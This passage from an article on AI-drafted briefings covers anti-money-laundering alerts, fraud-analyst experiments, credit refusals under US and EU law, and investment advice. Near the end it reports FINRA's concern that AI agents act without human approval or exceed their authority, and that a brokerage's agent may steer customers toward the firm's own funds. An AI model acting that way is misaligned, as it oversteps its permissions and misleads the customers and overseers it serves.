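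The researchers then built a system that divides the work among several AI agents, including one that checks the draft against the data. Six investigators at a financial technology company gave its drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues convert the second score into a time saving of "around 61%", but 61% is just 3.06 divided by 5, and they did not report timing anyone's work.

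OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a later system to look for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Detection, Attribution, Narration*). A statistical model scores each customer and estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the score. A language model then turns the ten most influential facts into a short explanation, with a list of warning signs and the evidence for each.

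In the system's first month, analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. This improvement doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the bank changed its detection method at the same time, and the analysts had seen the explanations, which may have influenced their decisions. The analysts did say that the explanations made the work easier.

Zhang and colleagues also had independent evaluators score explanations of 20 alerts. The model the bank chose averaged 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but 2.90 for completeness. Across the three models tested, common errors included misreading the ratio of money in to money out and overstating a fact's influence, sometimes tenfold. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test couldn't show whether the explanations make innocent customers look guilty.

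The customer's age had the most influence on OCBC's model, which flagged older people more often. The researchers suggest that criminals may find older people easier to recruit. Even if that is true, an investigator would learn nothing about what the customer had done from seeing "aged 71" listed as a warning sign in a briefing.

Some designs tie every sentence of a draft to the detection model's output. *SCAFDS* (2026) leaves out a statement about a suspicious transaction unless that transaction influenced the model's score by more than a set amount. This makes statements traceable, but the draft shows only what influenced the model. Marsh's sales in October 2025 are the best evidence in her favour, and such a draft could omit them if they had little influence on her score.

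The numbers in a briefing need a separate check. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a language model without access to supporting documents had an error rate of 11% for figures and dates and 14% for citing policies that did not exist. People make such mistakes too. A sample report in FinCEN's 2003 guidance gives the range of a grocery store's deposits as $4,446 to $9,729, then puts 22 of them between $9,150 and $9,980. Software that recalculated each range from the account records would catch the contradiction.

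### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

The most careful experiments with professional analysts predate today's AI agents. They tested a fraud score and a list of the facts behind it rather than a written briefing. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts decided about 25% faster but less accurately when they saw the score.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting. Three analysts reviewed online purchases, 500 under each condition, and could approve, reject or escalate each one. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, compared with half in the earlier experiment.

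The researchers measured the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. With their weights, approving a fraudulent purchase cost 3.75 times as much as blocking a genuine one of the same value. They also added ten minutes of a senior analyst's time for each escalated case.

| What the analysts saw | Average time | Sure of their decision | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
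| Purchase data only | 79 seconds | 12% | 9.5% |
| Data and fraud score | 51 seconds | 24% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and a genuine explanation (three methods) | 58 to 67 seconds | 27% to 36% | 9.7% to 11.6% |
| Data, score and a random explanation | 56 seconds | Similar to score alone | 9.0% |

The score saved time without a clear change in revenue. The explanations slowed the analysts down and made them more confident, but did not improve their results. Explanations made of randomly chosen facts worked about as well as genuine ones. There were only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the differences. Still, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later found a similar pattern with AI agents, where a new display made people more confident in wrong answers.

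Explanations written by language models have not clearly done better. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that such explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on an AI. But the participants were predicting incomes and reoffending, so the result may not apply to fraud analysts.

No newer controlled experiment seems to have tested AI-written briefings with fraud analysts. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a 500-case evaluation of a fraud-investigation system, which measured how well the system recovered evidence and whether its reasoning was consistent. The review recommends also testing whether such systems help analysts and whether analysts trust them too much. A bank can run part of that test by having analysts decide a sample of alerts from the account data alone.

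### A credit decision

A loan officer needs to separate what the lender has verified from what the applicant has said. *CredWise* (2026), a design for AI-assisted credit assessment, keeps the predicted risk, the lender's policy, the explanation and the financial analysis separate so that a reviewer can inspect each one. The officer also needs to be able to consider circumstances that the model handles badly. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives a recent job change and temporary hardship as examples.

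In this invented case, an applicant wants to borrow $18,000 for a car, and the agent proposes a refusal:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verified data | Average income over three months: $3,100 a month. Existing debt payments: $900 a month |
| Stated, not verified | New job since September at $4,800 a month |
| Factors behind the proposal | With the new loan's $380 payment, debt would take 41% of verified income. The lender's limit is 36% |
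| Missing evidence | Employment contract or a full month's payslip |
| Circumstances | Two months without work before the new job |
| Reason for the applicant, if refused | Verified income too low for the amount requested |
| Options | Request the contract, offer a smaller loan, or refuse |

If the contract confirms the new salary, debt payments would take 27% of her income, well within the limit. A briefing that gave only a risk score and a recommendation to refuse would not show how much the decision depends on the contract.

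In the United States, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the specific main reasons. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The lender must also give the real reasons, so if the model lowered her score mainly because of her short time in the job, the lender can't cite her income instead because it is easier to explain. A language model that writes up the decision may give a plausible but wrong reason, so the officer should check that reason against the factors that determined the result.

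### When does human review count?

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A credit decision may still count as solely automated even if a loan officer signs it. Where the law allows these automated decisions, the person affected can usually ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

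The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this rule to credit scoring in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

By the same reasoning, a court might treat an AI agent's recommendation as the decision if officers almost always follow it. Frequent agreement doesn't prove that officers aren't really reviewing the cases, because the recommendations may be good. A lender would be in a stronger position if it could show that officers saw the underlying evidence, had the authority and time to disagree, and sometimes did.

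Reviewing the full file doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people assessed defendants from a case file. Adding a risk score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions. The paper also sets out two tests of human control. A system should respond to the reasons people give, and its behaviour should be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A lending system would fail the second test if the loan officer couldn't request the missing contract.

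Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override their output. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, although the act makes an exception for those used to detect financial fraud.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, and they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for credit assessment, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same date. Systems already in use by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so European lenders can't wait until 2027 to make human review meaningful.

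### Investment advice

For investment advice, the briefing has to describe the customer's life as well as the product. In this invented case, a 61-year-old with $120,000 in savings asks a brokerage's agent whether to put $80,000 into a share fund:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pay off her $70,000 mortgage when she retires |
| Time horizon | Three years |
| Capacity for loss | Needs $90,000 in three years: $70,000 for the mortgage and $20,000 for emergencies |
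| Attitude to risk | "I don't mind a bit of risk" (turn 4) |
| Costs | The fund charges 1.2% a year, or $960 on $80,000 |
| Alternatives | A similar fund at 0.2% ($160 a year); a savings account or short-term government bonds |
| Conflicts of interest | The brokerage runs the more expensive fund and earns its fees |
| Missing | Her pension income and her other debts |

Her capacity for loss is lower than her attitude to risk suggests. After buying the fund she would have $40,000 left, so she would need $50,000 from the fund in three years. Ignoring interest and fees, a fall of more than 37.5% would leave her short, and share prices have fallen further than that before. An adviser who saw only "comfortable with some risk" could easily miss this.

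American brokers already have to consider most of these points. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest covers the customer's circumstances, the costs, reasonably available alternatives and the firm's conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest need their own field because an agent built by the brokerage may favour the firm's own funds, and the chat would not show why.

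FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, raised concerns about AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, including that they may act without human approval, exceed their authority, or reason in ways that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms decide where a person must be involved, monitor agents' access to data, and track their actions.

For an adviser, the most important of those actions may be something the agent has already told the customer. If the agent wrote "this fund would suit you", the brokerage may have made a recommendation before the adviser saw the case. The briefing should quote that sentence so the adviser can correct it before the customer buys.
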